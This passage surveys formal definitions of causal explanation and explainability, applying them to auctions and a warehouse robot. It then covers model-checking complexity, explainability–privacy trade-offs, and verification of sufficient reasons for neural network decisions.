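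Xu and colleagues slightly relax the assumption of unlimited inference. In their logic, agents know every logical truth, but they automatically know *why* a truth holds only if it is on a chosen list of self-evident truths. This relaxation helps with theorems, since an agent can know that a theorem is true without knowing why, but it doesn't help with reason codes. An agent who knows why φ is true and why φ implies ψ still knows why ψ is true, however long the chain of such steps becomes.

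Real people know less than the knowledge operator assumes, so a failed check is stronger evidence than a passed one, provided that the model is accurate and the agent has no other sources of information. In the hidden version of the hiring system, the applicant could not find out what she should have done, however intelligent or patient she was.

### When the answer is chance

In the last row of the table of auction runs, Bidder 1 tied for first and lost the draw. She could have won with the same bids, so a different result required no change to them. Under the definition of a temporal cause, the cause is then the empty set, a property that no run has.

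The public auction meets the internal requirement partly because X can be the empty set when Bidder 1 loses a tie, since the cause is then empty on every run that looks the same to her. Finkbeiner and colleagues interpret this as her knowing that her own actions were already optimal and that she lost because of something outside the model, such as randomness, which is a reasonable explanation for losing a draw.

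However, when chance is involved, this definition allows an agent to know why something will happen without knowing whether it will. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system, where the agents' actions settle everything else, an agent who knows the cause of something that happened also knows that it happened. If it had not happened on some run that looks the same to her, its cause on that run would be empty, while its actual cause contains at least what the agents did, so she would not know the cause. This argument fails when outcomes also depend on chance. Suppose Bidder 1 has tied for first in the public auction and will lose the draw, but nobody has announced the winner yet. The cause of her losing is already empty on every run she considers possible, so she formally knows why she will lose, although she does not know whether she will. Xu and colleagues avoid this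 by requiring an agent to know that something is true in order to know why.

A more serious problem is that a model can pass because it is vague. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how a screening program scores applicants, and models it as a program that may accept or reject any application. Every rejection then has an empty cause, since the same application could have led to an offer. The model passes the internal, external and full causal requirements. It also passes the internal counterfactual requirement, because "if she had applied exactly as she did, she might have got an offer" is true.

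Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a way to include chance in the explanation. An engineer can add an agent that flips coins to settle whatever the model left open, and let the flips vary along with the other actions when working out the cause. The system then has to give the applicant enough information about the flips, so the vague screening model no longer passes automatically. Rejecting empty causes is simpler, but then the public auction fails whenever there is a tie. "You lost a random draw" is an acceptable explanation if there really was a draw. If the coin flips stand for a scoring rule that nobody modelled, the engineer needs to find out the rule before checking anything.

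## Do the definitions disagree about the same event?

The papers that propose these definitions use different examples, so it is hard to tell whether two definitions disagree or only answer different questions. Applying all the definitions to one event, the invented one below, makes this easier to see.

A delivery robot in a warehouse can carry a passenger as well as parcels. It has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. At step 1, each sensor either reports an obstacle or stays silent. At step 2, the robot brakes if at least one of them reported. Let L = 1 if the lidar reported, C = 1 if the camera did, and B = 1 if the robot brakes:

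$$B = \max(L, C)$$

On the actual run, a pallet blocks the aisle, both sensors report it, and the robot brakes.

### What caused the braking?

Neither report passes the but-for test, because the other would have stopped the robot anyway. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to burn the forest down. Under the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, each report is a cause, because we may suppose that the camera had reported nothing, in which case the robot brakes only if the lidar reports. Under the 2015 version, we may hold the camera fixed only at its actual value, so only the two reports together are a cause.

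The temporal cause is "lidar or camera", because the braking still happens if we drop either report alone but not if we drop both.

"Lidar and camera" and "lidar or camera" look like contradictory answers. It helps to compare a second robot that brakes only if both sensors report, again on a run where both do:

| | Either report is enough | Both reports are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause, 2005 version | each report | each report |
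| Cause, 2015 version | the pair | each report |
| Temporal cause | lidar or camera | lidar and camera |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | each report | the pair |
| Smallest contrastive explanations | silence both | silence either one |

In the 2015 version, a cause made up of both reports means that preventing the braking would have required changing both. In a temporal cause, "lidar and camera" means that the braking needed both. An incident report that lists only "lidar and camera" as the cause could therefore describe a robot with a spare sensor or one without. Finkbeiner and colleagues made a similar complaint about tools that highlight events in a log. The 2005 version gives the same answer for both robots, and Halpern considers distinguishing them arguably an advantage of the 2015 version.

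Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, provide a way to translate between the two answers. They define causes for any logic that has counterfactuals. A statement X is a cause of an effect E if both are true, no weaker statement would do in place of X, and for some true statement D:

$$(\neg X \wedge D) \;\Box\!\!\to\; \neg E$$

In words, if X had been false and D still true, E would not have happened. The original Halpern–Pearl definition accepts only conjunctions of facts as causes, so it can't express "lidar or camera". Under that restriction, the cause is still the pair. If we also allow "lidar or camera", it replaces the pair, because it is logically weaker and the robot would not have braked if it had been false. The 2015 version and the temporal cause therefore agree about this robot and differ only in which sentences may state a cause.

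### Which sensor stopped the robot?

None of these answers identifies which sensor triggered the brakes, because the model has no variable for that. Many programming languages evaluate a condition such as "lidar or camera" from left to right and stop as soon as one part is true, so the robot may never have checked the camera's report. A model of this code needs a variable for "the camera stopped the robot", which is 1 only if the camera reported and the lidar did not. Halpern adds such a variable to the forest fire example. Applied to the robot, his analysis makes the lidar report the only cause under every version. The camera report is then not even part of a cause, although the minimal sufficient reasons stay the same.

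Suppose the software instead sets one of three flags ("lidar only", "camera only" or "both") and brakes if any flag is set. Each report is now a cause by itself, even under the 2015 version. We can hold "camera only" at its actual value of 0, so removing the lidar report leaves no flag set. As in the train example, replacing the flags with a single log entry changes the result, and the pair is the cause again.

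Causes and sufficient reasons can also coincide when we ask what explains the braking to someone. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that causal explanations of an image classifier's output are equivalent to sufficient reasons. A "causal explanation" here is an explanation relative to a set of contexts, not an actual cause. In Halpern and Pass's version, such an explanation must guarantee the outcome in every context the listener considers possible. Wherever the explanation is true, some part of it must also belong to a cause.

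For a listener who thinks any combination of reports is possible, "the lidar reported" meets these conditions, and so does "the camera reported". These are the two minimal sufficient reasons. But Kelly and Chockler's causal model has no variables between the pixels and the output. Suppose only the first report to arrive triggers the brakes, and the listener doesn't know which came first. "The lidar reported" no longer explains the braking to her, because the camera's report may have arrived first. "Both sensors reported" does explain it. Halpern and Pass get the same result for someone who doesn't know whether Suzy's or Billy's rock hit the bottle first.

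### Beliefs, corrections and the pallet

A goal-based explanation cites the robot's belief that there was an obstacle and its goal of avoiding a collision. It doesn't mention the sensors, but it is compatible with every verdict above. Suppose the program stores a belief in an obstacle whenever either sensor reports one, and brakes only if it has both this belief and the goal. If either had been missing, the robot would have driven on, so both pass the but-for test and every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts them as causes. A made-up reason, such as a belief that the program never reads, would fail this test.

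The pallet passes the test too, because without it neither sensor would have reported anything. The definitions disagree about the reports only because one sensor backs up the other. They agree about the pallet, which triggered both reports, and about the belief based on those reports.

Once the model includes the pallet, whether the robot would have braked without the lidar's report depends on why the report is missing. If the lidar is broken, the camera still reports the pallet and the robot brakes. If the lidar reports nothing because there is no pallet, the camera reports nothing either, and the robot drives on. The second case changes the cause of the lidar's report as well as the report itself, which is called *backtracking*. Structural causal models rule it out, but Lewis's kind of counterfactual can allow it, and Halpern and Pass show that even Billy's throw can then be a cause of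 the broken bottle. With backtracking, each sensor's report is a but-for cause of the braking. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot could manage without its lidar should rule out backtracking, as Halpern and Pass do by holding the background facts fixed, here the pallet.

In model reconciliation, the explanation depends on what the listener got wrong. If she already expected the robot to brake, the explanation is empty because she needs no correction. If she thought neither sensor had reported an obstacle, telling her about either the lidar's report or the camera's is enough. She might instead know about the lidar's report but believe that the camera reported nothing and that the robot brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle. The robot can then tell her either that the camera also reported one or that one report is enough.

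### What can the passenger know?

The passenger feels the robot brake but can see neither the aisle nor the sensor reports. She knows how the robot works, so she can narrow the possibilities to three runs: only the lidar reported, only the camera did, or both did. The temporal cause is "lidar" on the first run, "camera" on the second and "lidar or camera" on the third. Since she can't tell these runs apart, she doesn't know the cause.

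She fails the external causal explainability requirement, with the two sensors treated as agents and their reports as actions. The internal requirement would be useless here because the passenger has no actions that matter and the robot trivially meets that requirement.

A display that names every sensor that fired solves the problem. Unlike the auction signal of Finkbeiner and colleagues, which could hide who had bid, the display has to distinguish all three runs, because each has a different cause. Other definitions require less:

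| What she has to know | Lidar only | Camera only | Both | What the display must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal cause | lidar | camera | lidar or camera | every sensor that fired |
| Cause, 2015 version | lidar | camera | the pair | every sensor that fired |
| At least one cause, 2005 version | lidar | camera | each report | whether the lidar fired |
| At least one minimal sufficient reason | lidar | camera | each report | whether the lidar fired |
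| Smallest contrastive explanation | silence the lidar | silence the camera | silence both | every sensor that fired |
| Some change that would have prevented it | silence both | silence both | silence both | nothing |
| Minimal temporal sufficient reason | lidar or camera | lidar or camera | lidar or camera | nothing |
| Beliefs and goals | obstacle, avoid collision | obstacle, avoid collision | obstacle, avoid collision | nothing |

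If the display shows only whether the lidar fired, the passenger can always name one cause in the 2005 sense. If the lidar fired, its report is a cause whether or not the camera also reported. If it didn't, the camera's report is the cause.

Without any display, she knows that the robot would not have braked if neither sensor had reported. This knowledge meets Finkbeiner and Siber's general counterfactual requirement but not their ban on superfluous parts, because silencing both sensors is more than necessary on the runs where only one fired.

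Halpern and Pass's definition of explanation is compatible with external explainability, although the two seem to give opposite results for the display. Under their definition, "the lidar reported" is a nontrivial explanation for the passenger only before the display lights up, because afterwards she already knows it. The definition identifies what would be worth telling her, while external explainability requires that she already have the information.

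### Where the disagreement is real

Many of the differences between definitions disappear once we state which question each one answers. We might ask what was enough to stop the robot, what would have had to change, what the robot was trying to do, or what the listener got wrong, and each question has its own correct answer. Two definitions really disagree if they give incompatible answers to the same question about the same model.

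The 2005 and 2015 versions agree about whether the lidar report was a cause in the robot example if each part of a cause is also called a cause, a convention of Halpern's that Kelly and Chockler follow. Without it, the two versions seem to disagree. A lamp example that Halpern takes from Weslake is harder to reconcile. In a version adapted to robots, three detectors each place an obstacle on the left, in the centre or on the right, and the robot brakes if at least two of them agree. One detector indicates left and the other two indicate right, so the robot brakes.

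Under the 2005 version, the "left" reading is a cause, because the braking would have depended on it if one of the other detectors had also indicated left. Under the 2015 version, it is neither a cause nor part of one. The 2015 answer is better, because the other two detectors outvoted this one, so its reading contributed nothing to the braking.

Halpern and Pass describe another real disagreement. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He doesn't know the code, so he runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 version, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because entering the right code would have prevented it. If we instead consider what he would have done had he stayed, running away made no difference, because he would almost certainly have entered a wrong code. Halpern and Pass find this answer arguably more reasonable, but they prefer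 the 2015 answer if the code has only one digit.

The same problem arises when a sensor reports a number. Suppose a robot's only sensor is a lidar, the robot brakes for anything closer than 3 metres, and the lidar reports an obstacle at 1 metre. Under the 2015 version, this reading is a cause of the braking, because a reading of 10 metres would have prevented it. But if we consider only the closest alternative reading, and that is 1.1 metres, the robot would still have braked. A designer can avoid this problem by asking whether the robot braked because the reading was below 3 metres, instead of asking about the exact reading.

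The passenger's case is also a real disagreement, at least for anyone deciding whether to install the display. Without the display, the same robot meets some of the requirements and fails others.

### The definitions side by side

The definitions also differ in whether they always provide an explanation. Suppose a robot brakes at step 2 whatever its sensors report. No change to the reports would have prevented the braking, so the reports include no actual cause, and there is no contrastive explanation. There is still a minimal sufficient reason, which is the empty set, and a temporal cause, which is a property that every run has.

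Suppose that when a sensor reports, a robot brakes only half the time, at random. Carelli and colleagues require the effect to occur on every run with the same inputs, so by their definition the braking has no temporal cause. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe exclude such robots from the start.

Explanations can also be false in different ways. A sufficient reason is easy to get wrong by testing too few cases. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a classifier recognises a ladybug from a small set of pixels alone, but adding a few more pixels from the same photo changes its answer to a newt. Similarly, a robot might brake when only its lidar reports, but treat conflicting distances from the lidar and camera as a fault and keep moving. Testing the lidar alone would wrongly suggest that its report guarantees braking.

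The last column of the table gives an example of a false explanation for the original run, on which both sensors reported the pallet.

| Type of explanans | Relative to | Does one always exist? | Is it unique? | What to model | A false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation that makes people understand | audience and context | no | no | the audience | an obstacle symbol that appears at every stop |
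| Actual cause | choice of variables | no, the outcome may be unavoidable | no | variables and equations | "It braked because it was carrying parcels" |
| Cause the listener doesn't know yet | contexts she considers possible | no | no | equations and her uncertainty | "Only the camera reported" |
| Temporal cause | actual run and measure of closeness | no, chance may play a part | yes | all runs and closeness | "The cause is the lidar report" |
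| Minimal sufficient reason | actual run | yes on finite runs, not always on infinite ones | no | how inputs determine the outcome | "Carrying parcels guarantees braking" |
| Minimal temporal sufficient reason | system and effect | yes, if inputs determine outputs | yes | how inputs determine the outcome | "It brakes only if the lidar reports" |
| Smallest contrastive explanation | actual run and measure of closeness | no, the outcome may be unavoidable | no | how inputs determine the outcome, and closeness | "Without the lidar report, it would have driven on" |
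| Beliefs, goals and preferences | agent's program | only if the agent has them | yes, for fixed rules of selection | program and history | "It wanted to save its battery" |
| Correction of the listener's model | listener's model | yes, if the behaviour makes sense in the agent's own model, but it may be empty | no | both models | "The camera was silent" |
| Explanation the observer knows | what she can observe | no | depends on the type of explanans | all runs and her observations | "The passenger knows that the lidar reported" |

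## Can a tool verify explainability, and does it conflict with privacy?

The robot's passenger has only three runs to tell apart, so we could work out by hand what a display must show her. Most systems have far too many runs for that, and many never stop running, so a program can't try every run either. Finkbeiner and Siber proved that a checking algorithm exists for YLTL, their logic of time, knowledge and counterfactuals. Finkbeiner and colleagues built a prototype for part of YLTL², which adds temporal causes.

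### Translating YLTL

Finkbeiner and Siber translate each requirement into a first-order logic whose variables stand for points on runs, such as "step 2 of trace A". Apart from equality, the logic has three basic statements:

- A given fact is true at point x.
- Point x comes before point y on the same run.
- Points x and y have the same step number, possibly on different runs.

These are enough to express every operator in YLTL. "Eventually offer" is true at x if there is an offer at x or later on the same run. An agent knows φ at x if φ is true at the same step of every run that has looked the same to her so far. A counterfactual compares runs by closeness, which is itself defined by a temporal formula about three runs. This formula can't contain counterfactuals, because that would make the translation circular.

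The translation proves decidability because this first-order logic is less expressive than HyperQPTL, a logic for hyperproperties that already had a model-checking algorithm.

That algorithm can be extremely slow because it represents formulas as automata. "Some run" is easy to handle, but "not" requires an automaton that accepts exactly what the old one rejected, and this can be exponentially larger. "Every run does this" means "there is no run that doesn't", so each switch between "every" and "some" can cause another exponential increase. If an automaton with n states grew to 2ⁿ states each time, 3 states would become 8, then 256, then about 10⁷⁷. Regaud and Zimmermann (2025), in *The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL*, list model checking for HyperQPTL as complete for this kind of growth, so no algorithm can avoid it in general.

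For YLTL, the height of this tower of exponentials depends on how deeply knowledge and counterfactual operators are nested. Finkbeiner and Siber note that logics with only knowledge and time scale just as badly, and that their own requirements contain little nesting. They leave a practical tool to future work.

### Why are sets of runs harder?

A requirement in YLTL² can begin with "there is a property X", where a property is a set of runs. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues proved in *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) that no algorithm can check every formula that quantifies freely over such sets.

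The reason is that a set of runs can describe a computation. Each run in X can encode the entire memory of a computer at one moment. A formula can require X to contain the computer's starting memory and, for each memory in X, the memory at the next step. If the computer has unlimited memory, such an X exists exactly when its program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. The system under test doesn't matter, because X may contain runs that the system can't produce.

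*The Complexity of Second-order HyperLTL* (2023) showed that a checker would have to decide every statement about natural numbers, sets of numbers, and sets of such sets. One such statement is the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

Beutner and colleagues responded by allowing only the smallest or largest sets that meet some condition. Verification is still undecidable, but their tool, HySO, can approximate many such sets from above and below. Any verdict it returns is correct, though it may never return one.

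### Comparing causes instead of searching for them

Finkbeiner and colleagues don't need to search for X, because each effect on each run has exactly one temporal cause (possibly the empty set). An agent knows the cause if it is the same on all the runs that look the same to her. Two causes are the same if every sequence of actions belongs to both or to neither. The requirement "there is an X that she knows to be the cause" therefore becomes:

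$$\text{for every sequence } \rho:\quad K_a(\rho \in \mathit{Cause}) \;\lor\; K_a(\rho \notin \mathit{Cause})$$

This has the same form as the toy hiring program's requirement that a rejected applicant know whether a certificate would have helped.

Suppose Bidder 1 bids only at step 3 of the blind Dutch auction and loses. Let ρ be the alternative in which she also bids at step 2. If the first rival bid came at step 1, she would still have lost, so ρ belongs to the cause of her loss. If it came at step 2, she would have tied and might have won, so ρ doesn't belong to the cause. She can't tell which happened, so the auction fails the explainability check.

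The remaining steps turn this test into a formula about a single run:

1. Make a separate copy of the system's facts and states for each run that the requirement mentions, so that one long run can carry several others side by side.
2. Add a formula that forces each copy of a system run to follow the system's transitions.
3. Replace "for every run" with "for every way of setting these copied facts over time".

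The result is a formula of quantified propositional temporal logic, and an algorithm from the 1980s decides whether such a formula can be true. No program implements that algorithm, so the prototype passes an equivalent problem to AutoHyper, an existing model checker for hyperproperties.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that this method works for all of YLTL². Finkbeiner and colleagues have since corrected this, because the method can give a wrong result when "or" appears after "there is an X". Suppose a formula requires X to be the cause of one effect or the cause of another. The test checks one sequence ρ at a time, so it can use one side of the "or" for some sequences and the other side for the rest. The test may then pass even though no single X satisfies the formula.

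The corrected version excludes such formulas. It also requires the effect to be an ordinary temporal formula, one that doesn't mention knowledge or causes. A tool can therefore check that a bidder knows why she lost, but not that an auditor knows why the bidder didn't know. The corrected version still allows all the requirements in the paper.

In the worst case, the memory needed to check this restricted logic is again a tower of exponentials. But the internal, external and full causal requirements need only one switch between "every" and "some", so their worst-case memory use is exponential in the size of the effect and polynomial in the size of the system. Running time could still grow faster than memory use.

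Verifying that a bidder knows the cause of her loss can take less memory than writing out the cause. Carelli and colleagues showed that an automaton for a temporal cause can grow exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect, but comparing causes doesn't require writing that automaton down.

### What have the experiments tested?

Finkbeiner and colleagues ran the prototype on an Apple computer with 36 GB of memory. The table shows the verdicts and the times in seconds. The auction times range over tests with two to five bidders.

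| System | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind auction | no, 0.85–7.85 | no, 0.88–9.45 | no, 0.96–10.3 | yes, 0.22–0.27 |
| Public auction | yes, 0.78–7.24 | yes, 0.87–9.52 | yes, 0.81–10.3 | no, 0.30–1.21 |
| Auction with signal | yes, 0.86–8.03 | no, 1.02–9.92 | no, 1.02–10.4 | yes, except with two bidders, 0.24–0.29 |
| Rock Paper Scissors | yes, 0.49 | yes, 0.53 | yes, 0.55 | no, 0.24 |
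| Rock Paper Scissors with well | no, 1.02 | yes, 0.93 | no, 1.08 | yes, 0.29 |

In the auctions, "privacy" means that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding. In Rock Paper Scissors, it means that a player never knows that her opponent chose rock, except after a draw.

They also tested the cooperative version of Matching Pennies, with up to 12 players. Without the signal that tells a player when hers is the only mismatched coin, the game meets the three causal requirements only with two players. Adding the signal lets it meet the internal requirement with any number of players. The largest game has 4,096 transitions, one for each combination of coins. The time needed to check explainability grew polynomially with the number of transitions.

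But the number of transitions itself doubles with each player. In the auctions, going from four bidders to five multiplied the time needed to check the internal requirement by about 2.3. If the time kept growing at this rate, an auction with 20 bidders would take about 25 days to check, provided the computer had enough memory.

Twelve yes-or-no facts produce 4,096 combinations, and thirty produce about a billion. Screening software that reads a whole CV has far more than thirty. The results show that the method gives the right answers on small models with known rules, and that the worst-case tower doesn't make it useless there. They give little evidence about whether anyone could build an accurate model of such software, or check it.

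An engineer can sometimes shrink the model by hand. For Bidder 1's internal requirement, it doesn't matter which rival places a bid, so one fact, "some rival places a bid", can stand for all the rivals. The amount of computation then no longer depends on the number of bidders. But this smaller model can't be used to check whether Bidder 2's bids stay private.

Tools that explain single outcomes can work at a larger scale. Fionda and colleagues were able to use real event logs partly because their definition doesn't depend on which other runs a system can produce.

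### Hiding who made the bid

An explanation that helps one person can reveal private information about another, as Finkbeiner and colleagues point out, citing a 2025 survey of privacy in explainable AI by Nguyen and colleagues. In their example, an employer explains a rejection by telling the applicant that she asked for more than a certain salary. If she sees the employer accept a very similar application, she can work out roughly what the other applicant will earn.

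The same knowledge operator can express privacy. In the auction, Bidder 2's privacy requirement is:

$$\Box\,\neg K_1\, b_2$$

Here $b_2$ means that Bidder 2 is bidding at the current step, so the requirement is that Bidder 1 never knows this at that step. The public auction fails because it shows everyone's bids. The blind auction passes but doesn't explain losses. The auction with the signal announces only that the first bid has arrived, which explains Bidder 1's own part in her loss without revealing which rival made the bid.

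With two bidders, if the signal appears at a step when Bidder 1 didn't bid, Bidder 1 can tell that Bidder 2 triggered it. With three, Bidder 1 can't tell whether it was Bidder 2 or Bidder 3. But if Bidders 1 and 3 share what they see, or if one person controls both accounts, the signal can again reveal Bidder 2. An engineer can check for this by adding an agent to the model that observes everything Bidder 1 or Bidder 3 observes.

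The formula also misses some leaks. Suppose the blind auction has two bidders, and Bidder 1 bids at step 1 and loses. When the auction closes, she can infer that Bidder 2 also bid at step 1, because otherwise she would have won. The blind auction still passes, because the formula covers only what she knows at the moment of the bid. Replacing $b_2$ with "once $b_2$" fixes this, so the two-bidder blind auction fails. With three or more bidders, the auction with the signal passes even this stricter formula, since Bidder 3 could always have made all of Bidder 2's bids.

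Finkbeiner and colleagues say the requirement prevents Bidder 1 from knowing *whether* Bidder 2 bids, but their formula still allows her to know that Bidder 2 is not bidding. In the auction with the signal, she knows this at every step before the first bid. This can be sensitive in a Dutch auction, because it suggests that Bidder 2 was unwilling to pay the higher price.

The formula also doesn't account for probabilities. The auction passes even if Bidder 3 hardly ever bids, in which case Bidder 1 can be almost certain that the first bid came from Bidder 2.

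### When is the conflict unavoidable?

Sometimes no signal can both explain the cause to the agent and keep the secret from her. A system that meets the explainability requirement must give her at least as much information as one that announces only the exact cause, beyond what she already sees. If that announcement would reveal the secret, every system that meets the requirement reveals it too.

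In Matching Pennies, Finkbeiner and colleagues required that a losing player not learn which side Player 2's coin shows. With more than two players, the game meets this requirement until the signal is added. A different signal wouldn't help. If Player 1's coin is the only one that doesn't match, flipping it would have won the game, but she can know this only if she knows that all the other coins, including Player 2's, show the opposite side.

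Rock Paper Scissors with the well has the same problem. A player who lost with scissors could have avoided the loss by choosing rock if her opponent chose rock, but not if her opponent chose the well. So she can't know the exact internal cause without learning whether her opponent chose rock.

In the auction, the cause of Bidder 1's loss depends on when the first rival bid arrived but not on who made it, so with three or more bidders the designer can hide which rival bid first. But if Bidder 1 knows that she lost because she bid at neither step 1 nor step 2, she also knows that no rival bid at step 1. Announcing the time of the first rival bid only after the auction closes would delay this inference but not prevent it.

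When a system passes both checks, the privacy result deserves more confidence than the explainability result. The knowledge operator assumes perfect memory and unlimited inference, so it can overestimate what a person is able to work out. That makes the privacy check cautious, but it also means that someone may not understand a rejection even though the explainability check passed.

If the model leaves out runs, a system can wrongly pass as explainable, as in the Eightfold example. If the model includes runs that can't happen, agents seem to know less than they do, and the system may wrongly pass as private.

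### Repair and monitoring

Finkbeiner and colleagues suggest that a repair algorithm could add the fewest observations needed to make a system explainable without sacrificing privacy, but they leave this for future work.

For small systems, an engineer could already try every combination of signals. Ten candidate signals give 1,024 combinations. At the speeds reported for three bidders, checking the internal requirement and privacy for all of them would take about half an hour. Many of these checks are unnecessary, because an extra signal can only add to what an agent knows. If a set of signals reveals a secret, so does every set that contains it, and any subset of a set that fails to explain an outcome also fails to explain it.

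Another approach is to produce explanations while the system runs. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) uses the example of a wind turbine that overrides a command from its wind park because of local conditions. Its algorithm compares the turbine's model of itself with the park's model of the turbine. If the two models can't end in the same state, the algorithm removes assumptions about the turbine's situation, such as the wind speed, until they can. The removed assumptions are the explanation. The method resembles model reconciliation. It explains one mismatch at a time and doesn't check in advance that the park will always get the information it needs.

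A monitor watches actual runs without needing a model of the system. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) presented the first monitoring algorithm for requirements that quantify over sets of runs. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) showed that checking such requirements becomes decidable when the runs form a finite log. The check needs memory polynomial in the size of the log if the log is stored as a tree, in which runs share their common beginnings. If runs also share their endings, the log takes less space, but the check may need exponential memory.

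Neither paper applies monitoring to explainability. A log can show that a system isn't explainable if it contains two runs that look the same to an applicant but have different explanations. It can't show that the system is explainable, because a run that nobody has seen yet might look the same to her as a logged one but have a different explanation. For privacy, a log can prove that a bidder didn't know about a bid, but not that she did. If two logged runs look the same to Bidder 1 and only one includes a bid from Bidder 2, then Bidder 1 didn't know about that bid.

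A monitor for explainability would also need more than the log, because the record of a rejected application doesn't show what would have happened if the applicant had listed a certificate. To find out, someone has to rerun the program with the certificate added or use a model.

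## Do the definitions reach agents built from learned models?

Most of the formal definitions compare all the runs of a known system. This requires more than rerunning a screening program with one fact changed, which an engineer can do even if nobody understands how the program works. If a neural network chooses the actions, its weights are an exact model of how it chooses, but that model is far too large to write out as a transition system. Even in pure black and white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible 28-by-28 images. A full model would also have to describe which images the world can produce next.

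*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) separates methods that check one decision at a time from those that cover several steps, and notes that some give only probabilistic guarantees. Claims about explanations of learned agents also differ in strength. A proof covers every case in a stated set, a statistical estimate comes from a random sample and has a margin of error, and a spot check covers only the cases chosen for testing.

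### Proving a sufficient reason for a network's choice

A network verifier takes one condition on a network's inputs and another on its outputs, and either finds an input that meets both or proves that there is none. To test whether some facts are a sufficient reason for an action, we use the verifier to look for an input that keeps those facts but leads to a different action. If there is none, the facts are sufficient. A search for a minimal reason starts with all the facts fixed and tries to free them one at a time. It keeps a fact fixed only if freeing it would allow a different action.

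In 2023, Bassan, Amir and colleagues extended this method to agents that act repeatedly, in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*. Suppose a network N saw the inputs $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and chose the actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. An explanation picks a set of facts $E_i$ at each step, such that for every sequence of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that the environment allows:

$$\big(x_i \text{ agrees with } s_i \text{ on } E_i \text{ for all } i\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(N(x_i) = a_i \text{ for all } i\big)$$

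The environment's rules can make an explanation much shorter. If a robot's target never moves, fixing the target's position at the first step also fixes it at every later step, so the explanation needs to mention it only once.

The obvious way to check such an explanation is to give the verifier k linked copies of the network. This can take exponentially longer, since verifying even one copy is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues work forwards instead. While they free facts at one step, they keep everything at later steps fixed. If any action changes, the action at the current step must change too, so the verifier needs only one copy.

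The method was tested on agents that had learned to cross a grid. Each agent had eight inputs, including its own position, the target's position and obstacle readings. The 931 test cases consisted of 100 runs of 6 to 14 steps and opening portions of those runs.

| Search | Average time | Average number of facts | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reason, whole run at once | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
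| Minimal reason, step by step | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest reason, whole run at once | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Smallest reason, from contrastive explanations | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The averages include only solved cases, so the third row may describe mostly easy ones. The largest minimal reason in the first row contained 112 facts, all eight inputs at all fourteen steps, so it is a correct explanation but only repeats the log.

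These results are proofs if the rules for the environment are correct. Rules that allow impossible moves can make an explanation longer than necessary, but it remains sufficient. If the rules leave out possible moves, the tool may certify an insufficient explanation. The method also explains a fixed list of actions, whereas Frenkel and Rutman Moshe allow any effect that a temporal formula can describe but assume a finite model of the whole system.

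### How large can the network be?

Later work scaled to much larger networks, but mainly image classifiers that make one decision at a time, and it weakened the guarantee. A sufficient reason normally guarantees the outcome however the other inputs vary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) requires only that the outcome stay the same when each of the other pixels changes by at most a small amount ε.

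The largest network tested has 17 million parameters and 230,000 activations, the non-linear units that make verification hard. For images of handwritten digits, the standard method took about four hours per image and did not show that any pixel mattered. The verifier often ran out of time, and the method keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever that happens.

De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the pixels into three groups. The "invariants" are pixels that the verifier has proved can vary without changing the result. A pixel is a "counterfactual" if the verifier has found a change to the image that alters the result when that pixel is also allowed to vary. The rest are "unknowns". Sorting took an average of about 74 minutes per image over three images. On average, the explanation contained 457 of the 784 pixels, more than half of the image. Of these, 207 were counterfactuals and 249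 were unknowns, so the tool can't tell whether over half of the pixels in the explanation belong there. The counterfactuals are more useful. In one example, they point to a recognisable way of turning one digit into another.

The limit on changes matters more for a robot than for a digit classifier. In the test with colour photographs, the limit, ε, was 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. Removing a pallet from a camera image changes many pixels by more than that. An explanation of this kind can prove that the robot would still have braked with slight noise in the other pixels, but it doesn't cover what the robot would have done if the aisle had been empty.

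A verifier could save time by freeing many pixels at once, but testing each of them separately first is not enough. Two pixels can each be irrelevant alone and still matter together, like the lidar and camera that can each stop the warehouse robot. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this by adding up worst cases. For each rival class i, let $b_i$ be an upper bound on its lead over the network's answer, which is negative if it trails. Let $c_{ij}$ be a bound on how much pixel j could add to that lead. It is safe to free a whole set A of pixels if, for every rival i:

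$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0$$

For one network that reads traffic signs, this method found an explanation with 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while the earlier tool VERIX+ took 185 seconds to find one with 338. For another such network, the faster method's explanation was larger, with 333 pixels against 313. Its explanations are still provably sufficient, but they may include pixels kept only because the method's bounds were too loose. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also starts with a simplified network and refines it when necessary, which gave smaller explanations than the standard method within the same time limit.

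Pixels are also poor terms for explaining what a vehicle did. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that suggests an alternative, using a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The network's designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: two variables for the aircraft's state and two for other variation in the image. The benchmark only checks whether the output stays within a given range, but with the same construction, a sufficient reason could refer to the aircraft's state instead of hundreds of pixels. The proof would then cover every image the generator can produce, but it would not cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

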